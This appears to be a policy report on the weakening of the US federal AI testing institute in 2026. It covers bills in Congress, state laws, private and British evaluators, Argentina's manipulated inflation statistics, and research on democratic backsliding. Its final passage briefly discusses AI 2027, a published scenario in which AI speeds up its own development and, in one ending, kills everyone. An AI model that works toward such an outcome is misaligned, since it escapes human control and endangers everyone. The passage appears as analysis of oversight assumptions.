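OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving the institute's power. This weakens the suspicion that the White House stopped the reports as a favor to the industry. The Journal instead attributes the halt to officials who wanted security agencies to have more say. Still, OpenAI may simply prefer a technically skilled civilian institute to security officials who might delay its products, and it could do so without welcoming harsh public reports.

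### Argentina's inflation figures

Nobody can yet measure what the public has lost from the halt at CAISI, but economists have measured the effect of political control over official findings in Argentina. In early 2007, when inflation was rising before an election, the government of Néstor Kirchner took control of the price statistics at the national statistics office, INDEC. It removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index and had resisted pressure from the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, to reveal which shops supplied the prices. The office kept these names confidential so that nobody could pressure the shops. In the following years the government dismissed or sidelined other specialists and replaced them with more compliant people.

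INDEC kept its name and legal duties and continued to publish an inflation figure every month, but the figures were far too low. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), Alberto Cavallo collected prices from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online prices followed official inflation fairly closely. In Argentina they rose by more than 20 percent a year, while the government reported about 8 percent.

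The finding is convincing because a fault in Cavallo's method should have caused similar gaps in the other four countries. The error also accumulated, since over three and a half years prices rise by about 89 percent at 20 percent annual inflation but by only about 31 percent at 8 percent. The government had a financial motive as well as a political one, because understating inflation reduced what it owed on bonds linked to the official rate.

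The government then tried to silence private economists, including Bevacqua, by fining them in 2011 for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress began to publish an average of the private figures, because their office protected them from such fines. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for failing to provide accurate data, the first time it had taken this step against any member. The government introduced a new price index the following year, but many economists still distrusted it.

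After Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015, his government began rebuilding INDEC. It suspended the index, declared a statistical emergency and put Jorge Todesca, one of the economists the previous government had fined, in charge of the institute. Bevacqua returned but left again within months after a disagreement over how quickly to restart publication. INDEC published a new index in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November.

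INDEC regained formal approval within a year, after almost nine years of unreliable figures, but the historical record was harder to repair. INDEC still warns users to treat its figures from January 2007 to December 2015 with caution, which leaves a gap for anyone studying that period.

A dispute in the United States resembles the start of the Argentine one. On August 1, 2025, Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published weak employment figures and cut its estimates for the two previous months by 258,000 jobs. He claimed the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The bureau's career staff continued to produce the figures by its published methods, so the dismissal alone does not show that the numbers became unreliable. But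 it gave other officials reason to fear losing their jobs over an unwelcome result.

### Why AI findings are harder to check

INDEC's history suggests that an institute can keep its budget and publish on time while its findings become useless. It also suggests that new leaders can restore publication fairly quickly if some of the old experts are still available, though they cannot recover measurements that nobody made.

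The comparison with CAISSI fails in one respect, because INDEC published false numbers and CAISSI has mostly published none. When an institute publishes nothing, readers at least know that they lack information. Withholding results also leaves the government better informed than falsifying them does. If CAISSI still tests models and sends accurate results to the White House, officials can act on a danger even though the public doesn't know about it. So far the damage has mainly been to disclosure, and the institute may have kept most of its skill.

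Outsiders can also check prices much more easily than they can check an unreleased model. Cavallo needed only supermarket websites, and any Argentine shopper could tell that 8 percent was too low. No one can find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model without access to it, which the developer controls. Private evaluators can test some models before release, but only with the developer's permission. After release, researchers can run their own tests, especially if they can download the model, but by then attackers can use it too.

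Political control of AI findings could therefore go unproven for longer than political control of INDEC's findings did. If the White House suppressed a finding about an unreleased American model, UK AISI might be the only other public body able to notice, and only if the developer had let it test the same model.

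## What protects, replaces or restores an oversight body

Congress can protect an oversight body by writing its duties into law. If the body weakens anyway, states, foreign institutes or private evaluators may take over some of its work, and the government may rebuild it in response to an alarming new AI model. Some of each happened in the United States in 2026, with mixed results.

### What a modest statute would secure

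At the start of December 2026, there was still no law authorizing the American institute, by then called CAISSI. The bill most likely to change that was the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

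The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to maintain a testing center inside NIST, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it with an announcement. The center would take a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and would have to evaluate both American and foreign frontier models.

Two provisions address problems the institute had in 2026. Any White House interagency process on AI policy would have to include the institute's director, who could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June, officials restricted Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's with little apparent input from the institute. The department could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.

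The bill would do less for the center's independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so the department could replace a director within days, as it did in April. The bill sets no minimum staffing level, and the whole section would expire after five years.

The bill also leaves a large gap in disclosure. The director would have to publish standards and guidance, but only "may" publish evaluations of particular models. In 2026 the institute kept publishing guidance but stopped publishing most model assessments, which the bill would leave to the director's discretion. This matters because managers protect required work first when staff are short, as the Economic Research Service did.

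The center would also need a company's consent to release information the company had provided, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These limits might persuade a cautious developer to share an unreleased model, but they might also let the developer block a report of the model's flaws.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the institute's regular budget. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. Transformer explains that House rules bar bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million for the institute. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. Since Congress has funded the institute for years without an authorization, the annual appropriation will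 probably matter more than the amount in the bill.

Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the institute from political influence and attract talent. The claim about talent is more convincing, because applicants may care whether their employer will exist in three years. Their statutes did not stop CISA from losing a third of its staff or the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board from losing its quorum. A statute mainly protects an agency against abolition. This bill would also require an annual report to Congress on the center's budget and personnel gaps, which would make a decline easier to notice.

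### The larger proposal

On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the much broader Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers. The fees would make it harder for a hostile administration or Congress to underfund the institute, but they would also make it partly dependent on the companies it examines.

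The draft would create a system of private auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. It would work as follows:

1. The institute licenses the auditors and can revoke a license if an auditor loses its independence or uses obsolete methods.
2. Each AI developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hires a licensed auditor.
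3. The developer gives the auditor access to the company materials it needs.
4. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough, then reports to the institute.

Developers that broke the rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day. They would therefore have a legal duty to provide access, which they have never had for the institute's own tests. The experts would also work for several private organizations, whose staff no president can dismiss.

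But the administration would still control the licenses, and it could favor lenient auditors or delay applications from strict ones. The standard auditors would apply also leaves room for politics. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) calls a developer's precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor could measure the risk well and still find almost any precautions adequate by assuming larger benefits.

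*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was split into 11 bills because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed auditor. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need a yearly compliance audit.

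The FRONTIER Act would also give the government explicit authority over release. Auditors would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full written finding. The developer could challenge the order in court, and Congress would receive a copy of it.

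No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. The act would therefore limit improvised interventions, like the one against Anthropic in June, as well as authorize new interventions. Its main weakness is that the president could remove both the secretary and the under secretary at will, so the procedure would constrain a politicized decision but not prevent it.

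### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before then, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The article describes a bill that would give the institute $100 million a year, so he may have been trying to revive the larger package. None of the pieces had reached the House floor by mid-September. In early December, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States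 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. The main dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers. Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

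Democratic control makes a stronger bill more likely to pass Congress, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The modest bill has better prospects because both parties supported it in committee and it would impose no duties on developers.

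### State laws as a substitute

Unlike the federal institute, states can compel developers to act. California's SB 53, already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Those audits begin in 2028.

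Two California bills introduced in 2025 would help build a profession of AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify models, though certification would be voluntary for developers. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state.

None of these measures gives a state its own team of testers. A state official who receives an incident report can fine a company for filing it late, but may not be able to judge whether the company has understood the incident. States also cannot easily obtain federal intelligence about what foreign hackers or weapons programs are trying to do.

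The federal government has also tried to stop states from filling the gap in federal oversight. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

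In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but did not pass the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce it, so the pressure may only have delayed the bill.

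Supporters of a single federal rule argue that companies cannot easily follow 50 different ones. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, told Keith's panel that conflicting rules are especially hard on small businesses. This is a fair point about AI rules in general, but it is weaker for frontier safety laws, which place their main duties on very large companies. Also, if Congress overrides state laws before a federal system works, the country could have neither for a while.

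### UK AISI and evaluators invited by companies

UK AISI is the closest substitute for CAISI, because it has skilled staff, more money and regular access to American models. But that access depends on the companies' consent, and UK AISI cannot delay a release in the United States. Britain also chooses its tests to meet British needs, and what it learns from its own intelligence agencies may not reach American states or the public.

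The US government could also restrict British access to American models. Its June order to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, which on its face would include UK AISI's British staff unless the Commerce Department made an exception. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). An administration that wanted to prevent testing outside its control could use such controls to limit UK AISI, the best foreign tester.

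Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, often have excellent staff and can publish findings that a government would prefer to withhold. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation. But Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its report. Companies also have a reason to tolerate criticism, because an evaluator that never finds anything wrong does little to reassure customers.

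| Substitute | Who grants access | Who can compel the developer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Developers, under legal duties to report or hire auditors | State authorities, through the courts | State testers, federal intelligence, protection from federal preemption |
| UK AISI | Developers, voluntarily | Nobody | Power over American releases, secure access if Washington objects |
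| Evaluators invited by companies | Developers, voluntarily | Nobody | Guaranteed access, classified information as a matter of course |
| Licensed auditors, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act | Developers, under a legal duty | The US attorney general and participating states | Freedom from the administration's licensing decisions |

Classified information is hard to replace. A tester may find that a model can explain a step in making a weapon, but someone who knows what hostile groups have already tried can better judge whether the explanation would help them. If CAISI closed, the National Security Agency and other agencies would still have this knowledge, but the government would lose a civilian team that can combine it with technical testing and explain the results to developers.

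Authority over model release is different because CAISI never had it. Substitutes could tell officials that a model is dangerous, but officials could ignore them, just as they could ignore CAISI.

### Federal testing after Mythos

The same administration that removed "safety" from CAISI's name expanded its testing role in spring 2026, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In early May, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's priorities.

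*Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) describes how far the administration's language had changed. Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were considering a process in which developers would prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug." The voluntary order that Trump signed in June was much weaker and explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

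CAISI also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This is a running total, and the institute had kept testing throughout 2025, so many of the evaluations probably came before the alarm over Mythos. The total is therefore better evidence that the administration had not gutted the institute than that it had now revived it.

The institute's access to models improved, as five major American developers now had agreements with it, up from two. Its funding did not increase, although even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered it underfunded. Technical skill and resources therefore recovered only in part, since testing more models on the same budget can mean less time for each.

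The institute did not regain its independence, and may have lost more of it. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute, according to CNA, citing The Information. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House in October would report to both men. A White House official said the purpose was to fix coordination problems and bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions. The move would give the White House more control over the institute's findings, though it might well make them more influential.

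Public disclosure got worse because most model assessments were soon halted. The government gained practical authority over releases, as it showed with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the institute only advised the people who used that authority.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she feared that evaluations would become "another political tool." Later events partly support her, because the White House withheld more of the results, though nobody has shown that it changed any.

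This pattern fits the needs of frightened officials, who sought more access because they wanted to know what Mythos and its successors could do. They had no similar need to inform the public or make the testers more independent. A crisis can therefore restore the parts of an oversight body that are useful to people in power without changing the rest.

Congress could press for the other parts. In June, Senator Budd's office asked for CAISI to keep publishing, and from January 2027 Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena officials. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members, plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents. Subpoenas could reveal which findings the White House withheld, though the White House may fight them to protect advice to the president. Hearings cannot supply the institute with staff or a director.

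### Evidence of a durable recovery

The institute declined unevenly, and in one respect it gained ground. Between May and November 2026 it gained access to more developers' models, but it lost its permanent director and stopped publishing most assessments. Anyone who looked only at the new agreements or only at the publications would have wrongly seen a revival or a collapse.

A new law or a burst of testing would therefore be weak evidence of lasting recovery. Better evidence would differ for each part of governance capacity:

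- Technical skill and resources: Congress appropriates much more than $10 million for at least two years in a row, and most of the experienced testers stay.
- Independence: a permanent director reports something that the White House or a major developer dislikes, and keeps the job.
- Authority to act: a public rule sets out what happens when a model fails a test, and officials follow it when a popular American model fails.
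- Public disclosure: the institute publishes a list of the models it tests and resumes regular assessments, including unfavorable ones of American models.

These signs would be stronger evidence if they appeared when no frightening new model was in the news. The May 2026 agreements looked like a recovery for about a month, until the halt to publication. An institute that kept its funding, staff and freedom to publish through a quiet year, and then through a change of president, would have stronger protection than any of the bills in Congress could provide alone.

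## How changes of regime affect administrative capacity

An oversight body's main protections come from outside it. Courts can reverse an unlawful dismissal, legislators can demand an explanation, reporters can reveal a suppressed finding, and voters can remove the government. If these checks weaken throughout a country, we might expect its AI oversight bodies to weaken too. Research on other parts of government only partly supports this expectation.

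Regime type means how a country's rulers gain power and what limits them. State capacity means whether the state can carry out what they decide, such as collecting a tax or testing an AI model. Democracies and dictatorships can both have competent or incompetent agencies. Regime trajectory is the direction in which a political system is moving, above all whether courts, the legislature, the press and elections still constrain the executive. Treating "authoritarian" as a synonym for "incompetent" assumes without evidence that weakening these constraints ruins a country's agencies.

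### Measuring democracy and capacity

The research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) produces some of the most widely used democracy scores. It asks experts on each country about hundreds of features of the political system, and typically five or more experts rate each one. A statistical model combines their ratings into indicators, which V-Dem combines into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, political freedoms, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive.

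Two V-Dem indicators are particularly relevant to agencies. One measures whether public officials follow the rules and treat people impartially. The other measures whether the state appoints officials for their skill or for their personal and political connections. Both measure independence more than technical skill, since an impartial official may not know how to test an AI model.

The impartiality indicator is also a component of the Liberal Democracy Index, so when it falls, the index falls slightly. The two will therefore be somewhat correlated even if democracy has no effect on administration.

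A common measure of state capacity is the index in Hanson and Sigman (2021), *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, which covers a state's ability to raise revenue, keep order and administer policy. Because capacity can't be observed directly, Hanson and Sigman estimate the level that best accounts for 21 imperfect indicators of it. They designed the index to be distinct from regime type, according to Our World in Data's *State capacity*, which makes it better suited than V-Dem's democracy index to testing whether regime type and capacity affect each other. But the data end in 2015, before any AI safety institute existed.

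Neither source can show what happens to one small agency. The US government employs about two million civilians, so an institute with 100 staff would account for roughly one in 20,000 of them. An expert who rates the impartiality of American officials will probably think of prosecutors and immigration officers, and may never have heard of an AI testing center. An agency can also be stronger or weaker than the government around it. An institute's budget, staff and publications are therefore much better evidence of its capacity than any national score.

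### Why weaker checks might weaken an agency

Where checks are strong, a minister who fires a scientist over an unwelcome result risks a lawsuit, a hearing and bad headlines. A government with enough power can remove these risks. Hungary's Constitutional Court ruled that the state could not dismiss civil servants without giving a reason. Parliament responded in 2011 by making "lack of loyalty" a valid reason, according to *Democratic Backsliding and Public Administration* (Bauer, Peters and colleagues, 2021), a collection of country studies.

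Weaker checks also make decline harder to notice. An agency's staffing rarely makes news unless a legislator or auditor asks about it. If nobody asks, the agency can lose its best people before outsiders realize anything is wrong.

Some experts will leave without being told to. A tester has less reason to stay if she expects her superiors to suppress her findings and knows of no court or committee that would help. The government may welcome her departure. Apolitical's *Bureaucracy and democracy*, by researchers who study Brazil, argues that authoritarian leaders need officials to be loyal or silent because officials can expose illegal acts.

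Other officials could resist from inside, by working slowly or sabotaging orders, but they seem to do so less often than politicians fear. Bauer and colleagues cite research that found most civil servants complied with the Reagan administration, even though its program of smaller government gave many of them a reason to resist. In Hungary there was almost no resistance. An agency's staff are therefore unlikely to replace the external checks it has lost.

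### Why they might not

A ruler who has escaped these checks may still want a capable state. According to Bauer and colleagues, populist governments ignore the civil service they inherit, use it, or sideline it by giving its work to loyalists. A leader who wants to control society needs competent police and tax collectors, and usually has to recruit them from the same educated elite he campaigned against. If he fears foreign cyberattacks, he has a similar reason to want good AI testers, though he may want them to report only to him. Ignoring the civil service can strengthen it, because career officials then run the government with little direction from above.

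An agency can also decline while the regime stays the same. A stable democracy may cut every budget after a recession, or freeze hiring for so long that its specialists retire without successors. The agency then loses its staff even though voters can still replace the government.

Administrative capacity can also affect the regime. The party that changed Hungary's political system won its first large majority in 2010 partly because of a financial crisis and the previous government's poor performance. Poor administration thus helped bring about the change of regime. A financial crisis can also damage both democracy and administrative capacity, by turning voters against established parties and shrinking budgets. If a country's democracy and its agencies decline together, we cannot infer from that alone which caused the other, if either did.

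### The J-shaped relationship

Comparisons across countries suggest that democracy's effect on administrative capacity depends on how democratic a country already is. In *Democracy and State Capacity*, Bäck and Hadenius (2008) found a J-shaped relationship in data that follow many countries over time. A small increase in democracy reduced administrative capacity where the level of democracy was low, made no difference in the middle of the range, and strongly increased capacity where the level was high.

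Bäck and Hadenius attribute this to differences in who controls officials. A strong autocrat can sometimes control them well from above, while voters and the press can do so from below in a full democracy. A half-democratic country may have lost the autocrat's control before its voters and press can take over.

*Does Democracy Produce Quality of Government?* (Charron and Lapuente, 2010) reports that other researchers have found the quality of government to be highest in strong democracies, fairly high in strong autocracies and lowest in between. Those researchers describe the pattern as a U, a J or an S, depending on their statistical methods. Charron and Lapuente argue that democratic leaders have a strong incentive to improve the administration only once a country is fairly rich, because poorer voters have more urgent needs than a better civil service.

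Researchers also disagree about whether a country has to build a strong state before it introduces democracy. *Awakening Leviathan* (Wang and Xu, 2018) challenges the common view that it does. On the other side, *Democracy, political partisanship, and state capacity in Latin America* (Grassi and Memoli, 2015) lists several ways democracy can hurt a weak state. Polarized parties can destabilize it, and citizens' demands can overload it.

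If the J-curve also worked in reverse, a rich and long-established democracy would have the most capacity to lose by becoming less democratic. It may not work that way. Bäck and Hadenius published in 2008, after a period in which more countries were gaining democracy than losing it. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 27 countries becoming more democratic and 12 becoming less so in 2005, compared with 18 and 44 in 2025. A government that weakens democracy also inherits trained staff and working procedures, so its agencies might keep functioning for years after the checks on it have weakened.

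Some newer evidence comes from the 18 democratizing countries. Impartial public administration improved substantially in 12 of them, and no other indicator improved substantially in more. Nord and colleagues identify democratizing countries with a narrower index of electoral democracy that excludes this indicator, so their method does not guarantee this result. But experts who see a country becoming freer may also rate its officials more favorably, and the other six countries democratized without a substantial improvement in administration.

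### Hungary and Italy

The country studies in Bauer and colleagues describe what happened inside governments during democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually weaken democracy. The book lists five things such leaders can change about an administration, and Hungary and Italy differed on nearly all of them.

| | Hungary from 2010 | Italy's populist governments, 2001–2019 |
|---|---|---|
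| Structure | A few very large ministries and a stronger prime minister | Little reorganization of central government |
| Resources | Department heads lost control of their budgets | Across-the-board cuts, much like those of other parties |
| Personnel | Purge of almost the entire top four levels | Most senior managers kept their posts |
| Norms | Disloyalty became a ground for dismissal | Performance pay, which soon lost its funding |
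| Accountability | Weaker freedom of information law | More published data, but weak anticorruption bodies |

In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution. For the book's Hungarian chapter, György Hajnal and Zsolt Boda interviewed 22 senior officials who had been managers both before and after that election. Several said the administration had become much faster. One recalled that everybody used to leave at half past four, but staff now worked late or at weekends if the job required it.

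Another official raised concerns with a state secretary about pushing everything through by force. The state secretary replied that following professional standards would cause so many debates that the reforms might stall, and that it was better to turn everything upside down and correct the mistakes afterwards. This is a serious argument for political control, and some of the officials agreed with it.

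Hajnal and Boda conclude that staff worked harder out of fear rather than professional duty. Morale was low, experienced experts left, and officials showed less initiative. The government carried out its policies faster, but the overall quality of governance fell. Orbán's senior officials had to at least appear loyal to his party, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise. Still, we cannot tell from 22 interviews how large the decline was.

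The decline of the Hungarian civil service began before Orbán. In 2006 a Socialist-Liberal government abolished the post of permanent state secretary, the most senior career position, and many well-known administrators left. Orbán's governments politicized the service much further.

Italy's populist parties promised large changes to the bureaucracy and made few. In 2002, Silvio Berlusconi's government extended political appointments further down the hierarchy and abolished the minimum term for senior managers, which made them easier to replace. But his coalition did not have enough loyal candidates to fill the vacancies, so it kept most of the existing managers. It restored a minimum term in 2005. The coalition of the Five Star Movement and the League, which took office in 2018, fell the following year with its civil service reform still in draft.

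Italy's watchdogs fared worse than the rest of its administration. The country set up its first anticorruption agency in 2003, after criticism from the OECD, but gave it few resources and a narrow mandate, and closed it in 2008. The 2018–19 coalition curbed the regulatory powers of a later anticorruption authority, saying it wanted to speed up public works. The authority's head, Raffaele Cantone, warned that this would increase the risk of corruption, and resigned in the summer of 2019. A government can evidently weaken the bodies that constrain it while leaving most of the civil service alone.

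Hungary and Italy both had leaders who attacked the establishment, and the main difference between them was probably how much power those leaders had. Orbán had a huge majority and won repeatedly, while Italy's populists governed in quarrelsome coalitions that could collapse at any time. Whether a leader has the votes, the time and enough qualified supporters to replace an agency's staff is therefore a better guide to what will happen to it than the leader's rhetoric.

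Changes like Hungary's can outlast the government that made them. In Poland, the Law and Justice party brought much of the administration under its control after 2015 and lost power in 2023. The new government began reversing the changes at once, but some have been hard to undo, and in 2025 Poland was still below its 2015 level of democracy, according to Nord and colleagues.

### Capable autocracies and neglectful democracies

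Some authoritarian states have capable agencies, so weaker democracy does not always mean weaker administration. China has one of the lowest scores on the Liberal Democracy Index, but its government can carry out large and complicated policies. An AI institute in such a state could have excellent testers and the power to stop a release, but it would be unlikely to publish a finding that embarrassed the leadership.

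Competent administrators do not necessarily defend democracy. Germany had a professional civil service in the 1920s, with strong barriers against politicization. In the chapter on Germany in Bauer and colleagues' book, Bastian Strobel and Sylvia Veit show that many civil servants welcomed the end of democracy and helped the Nazis transform the state. So hiring AI testers on merit does not ensure they will refuse to serve a government that has escaped its other checks.

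Democracies can neglect agencies even when elections and courts are not under threat. After the 2008 financial crisis, Italian governments of several parties limited how many departing staff they replaced and cut temporary jobs. This spared permanent employees from dismissal but left the public sector with a much older workforce. In the United States, Congress kept the AI institute's regular budget flat under both Biden and Trump, so a change of regime cannot explain its low funding.

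A government may also strengthen one kind of oversight while weakening another. The second Trump administration has expanded testing of AI models for national security risks. Meanwhile, it ordered the office that checks federal contractors for discrimination to stop all investigations and proposed cutting its staff by 90 percent. It also changed the priorities of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, and about 70 percent of the division's attorneys then left, according to Nord and colleagues. The administration argues that diversity programs are a form of racial discrimination, so it regards the change as a correction of civil-rights policy. Whether or not that view is right, the government now has fewer people who could investigate a complaint that a hiring tool discriminates against Black applicants.

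Even this division between security and civil rights has exceptions. The cybersecurity agency CISA has shrunk sharply, while the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is investigating the leading AI companies. A scenario in which every security agency gains and every consumer agency loses would be too simple for the United States in 2026.

### The latest score for the United States

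The United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, and now ranks 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem calls this by far the largest one-year US drop since 1789. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries followed a larger drop. The uncertainty range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so even its upper end is well below the 2024 score.

Two of the indicators that fell most are directly relevant to oversight bodies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the likelihood that Congress would investigate misconduct by the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and the likelihood that a body outside the legislature would do so fell from 3.2 to 1.4. The score for impartial public administration also fell significantly. V-Dem rates elections only in years when they take place, so they barely affected the result.

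Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticize the report that presents these figures. In a commentary printed in the same report, they object to its "inflated language" and its neglect of uncertainty. They also consider the boundaries between its regime categories arbitrary, which matters because the report emphasizes that the United States lost its status as a "liberal democracy." A small example of the language is the claim that legislative constraints on the president lost a third of their value, when the score fell 29 percent, from 0.86 to 0.61.

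These objections mainly concern the report's account of the world as a whole. The four investigators stand by the data and call the American decline the year's "big story." A more basic worry is that the experts may share political sympathies or react to the same alarming news. Having several experts rate each indicator protects against one eccentric opinion but not against a bias they share. Such a bias could have exaggerated the drop, but it probably doesn't explain all of such a large decline, since Congress did investigate less and civil-rights offices did lose staff.

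The score also describes the country as of December 31, 2025, before the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals and the opposition's victory in the November 2026 elections. That victory suggests that elections still constrain the president.

V-Dem's national score also does not show what happened at the AI institute. The institute apparently kept its technical staff in the year of the record drop, and its main losses came in 2026, which V-Dem has not yet scored. A national decline might have made those losses easier to inflict, but establishing that would require tracing the decisions behind them.

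### Where the link is strongest

The evidence suggests that when a change of regime weakens checks on the government, damage to an agency's capacity becomes more likely, but not certain. Governments also tend to damage some parts of that capacity more than others. No study has measured this link for AI oversight bodies, so the differences between the four parts of capacity are inferred from the country studies and from what a government stands to gain.

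Public disclosure is probably the administrative function most vulnerable to a change of regime. A government that stops publishing results can still read them itself, so it loses little and avoids embarrassment. Hungary weakened its freedom of information law within a few years of Orbán's victory. Nord and colleagues find that freedom of expression is declining in 44 countries, more than for any other aspect of democracy. Without a free press, outsiders are less likely to learn of a suppressed finding. But a government can also corrupt official findings while still holding competitive elections, as Argentina's did with its inflation figures.

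Independence is nearly as vulnerable to a change of regime, because it depends heavily on protection from courts and legislatures. Hungary's purge and its loyalty rule are the clearest evidence of this. Italy's experience suggests that officials can keep their posts through several populist governments if none is strong enough to replace them.

The effect on technical skill is much harder to predict. In Hungary, experienced experts left their posts, but a ruler who wants to know what foreign models can do has good reason to keep the staff who test them. He has less reason to keep specialists in discrimination or consumer harm. Skill may also decline slowly, because long-serving staff do not all leave at once. Neglect can destroy it even in a healthy democracy.

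A government's authority to act may grow as checks on it weaken. Hungary's government could carry out decisions faster after 2010, and the US government moved quickly against Anthropic's models in June 2026. A leader who faces little resistance from courts or legislators can quickly stop a dangerous release, but can also quickly stop a competitor of a favored company or approve a model that the government's own testers consider unsafe.

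## How published AI scenarios treat government oversight

Anyone who writes a scenario about advanced AI has to assume something about what the government can find out and what it can stop. The assumption may take only a sentence or a footnote, so readers can easily miss it.

The best-known example is AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In the "race" ending AI kills everyone, and in the "slowdown" ending a small committee controls the AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five possible futures so that officials can test their policies against them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization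 Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It is a risk analysis rather than a scenario, but it also depends on assumptions about who can restrain whom.

### What the testers can change

AI 2027 includes the US institute under its original name, AISI. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows AISI, the National Security Council and the Department of Defense a model called Agent-2, which is only a little worse at hacking than the best humans. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, "basically the only actor that can stop them now." In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland list 50 officials who know what the model can do, with 15 at the White House, ten each at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five at AISI. AISI reports no finding and has no further part in the months up to October 2027 or in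 the slowdown ending.
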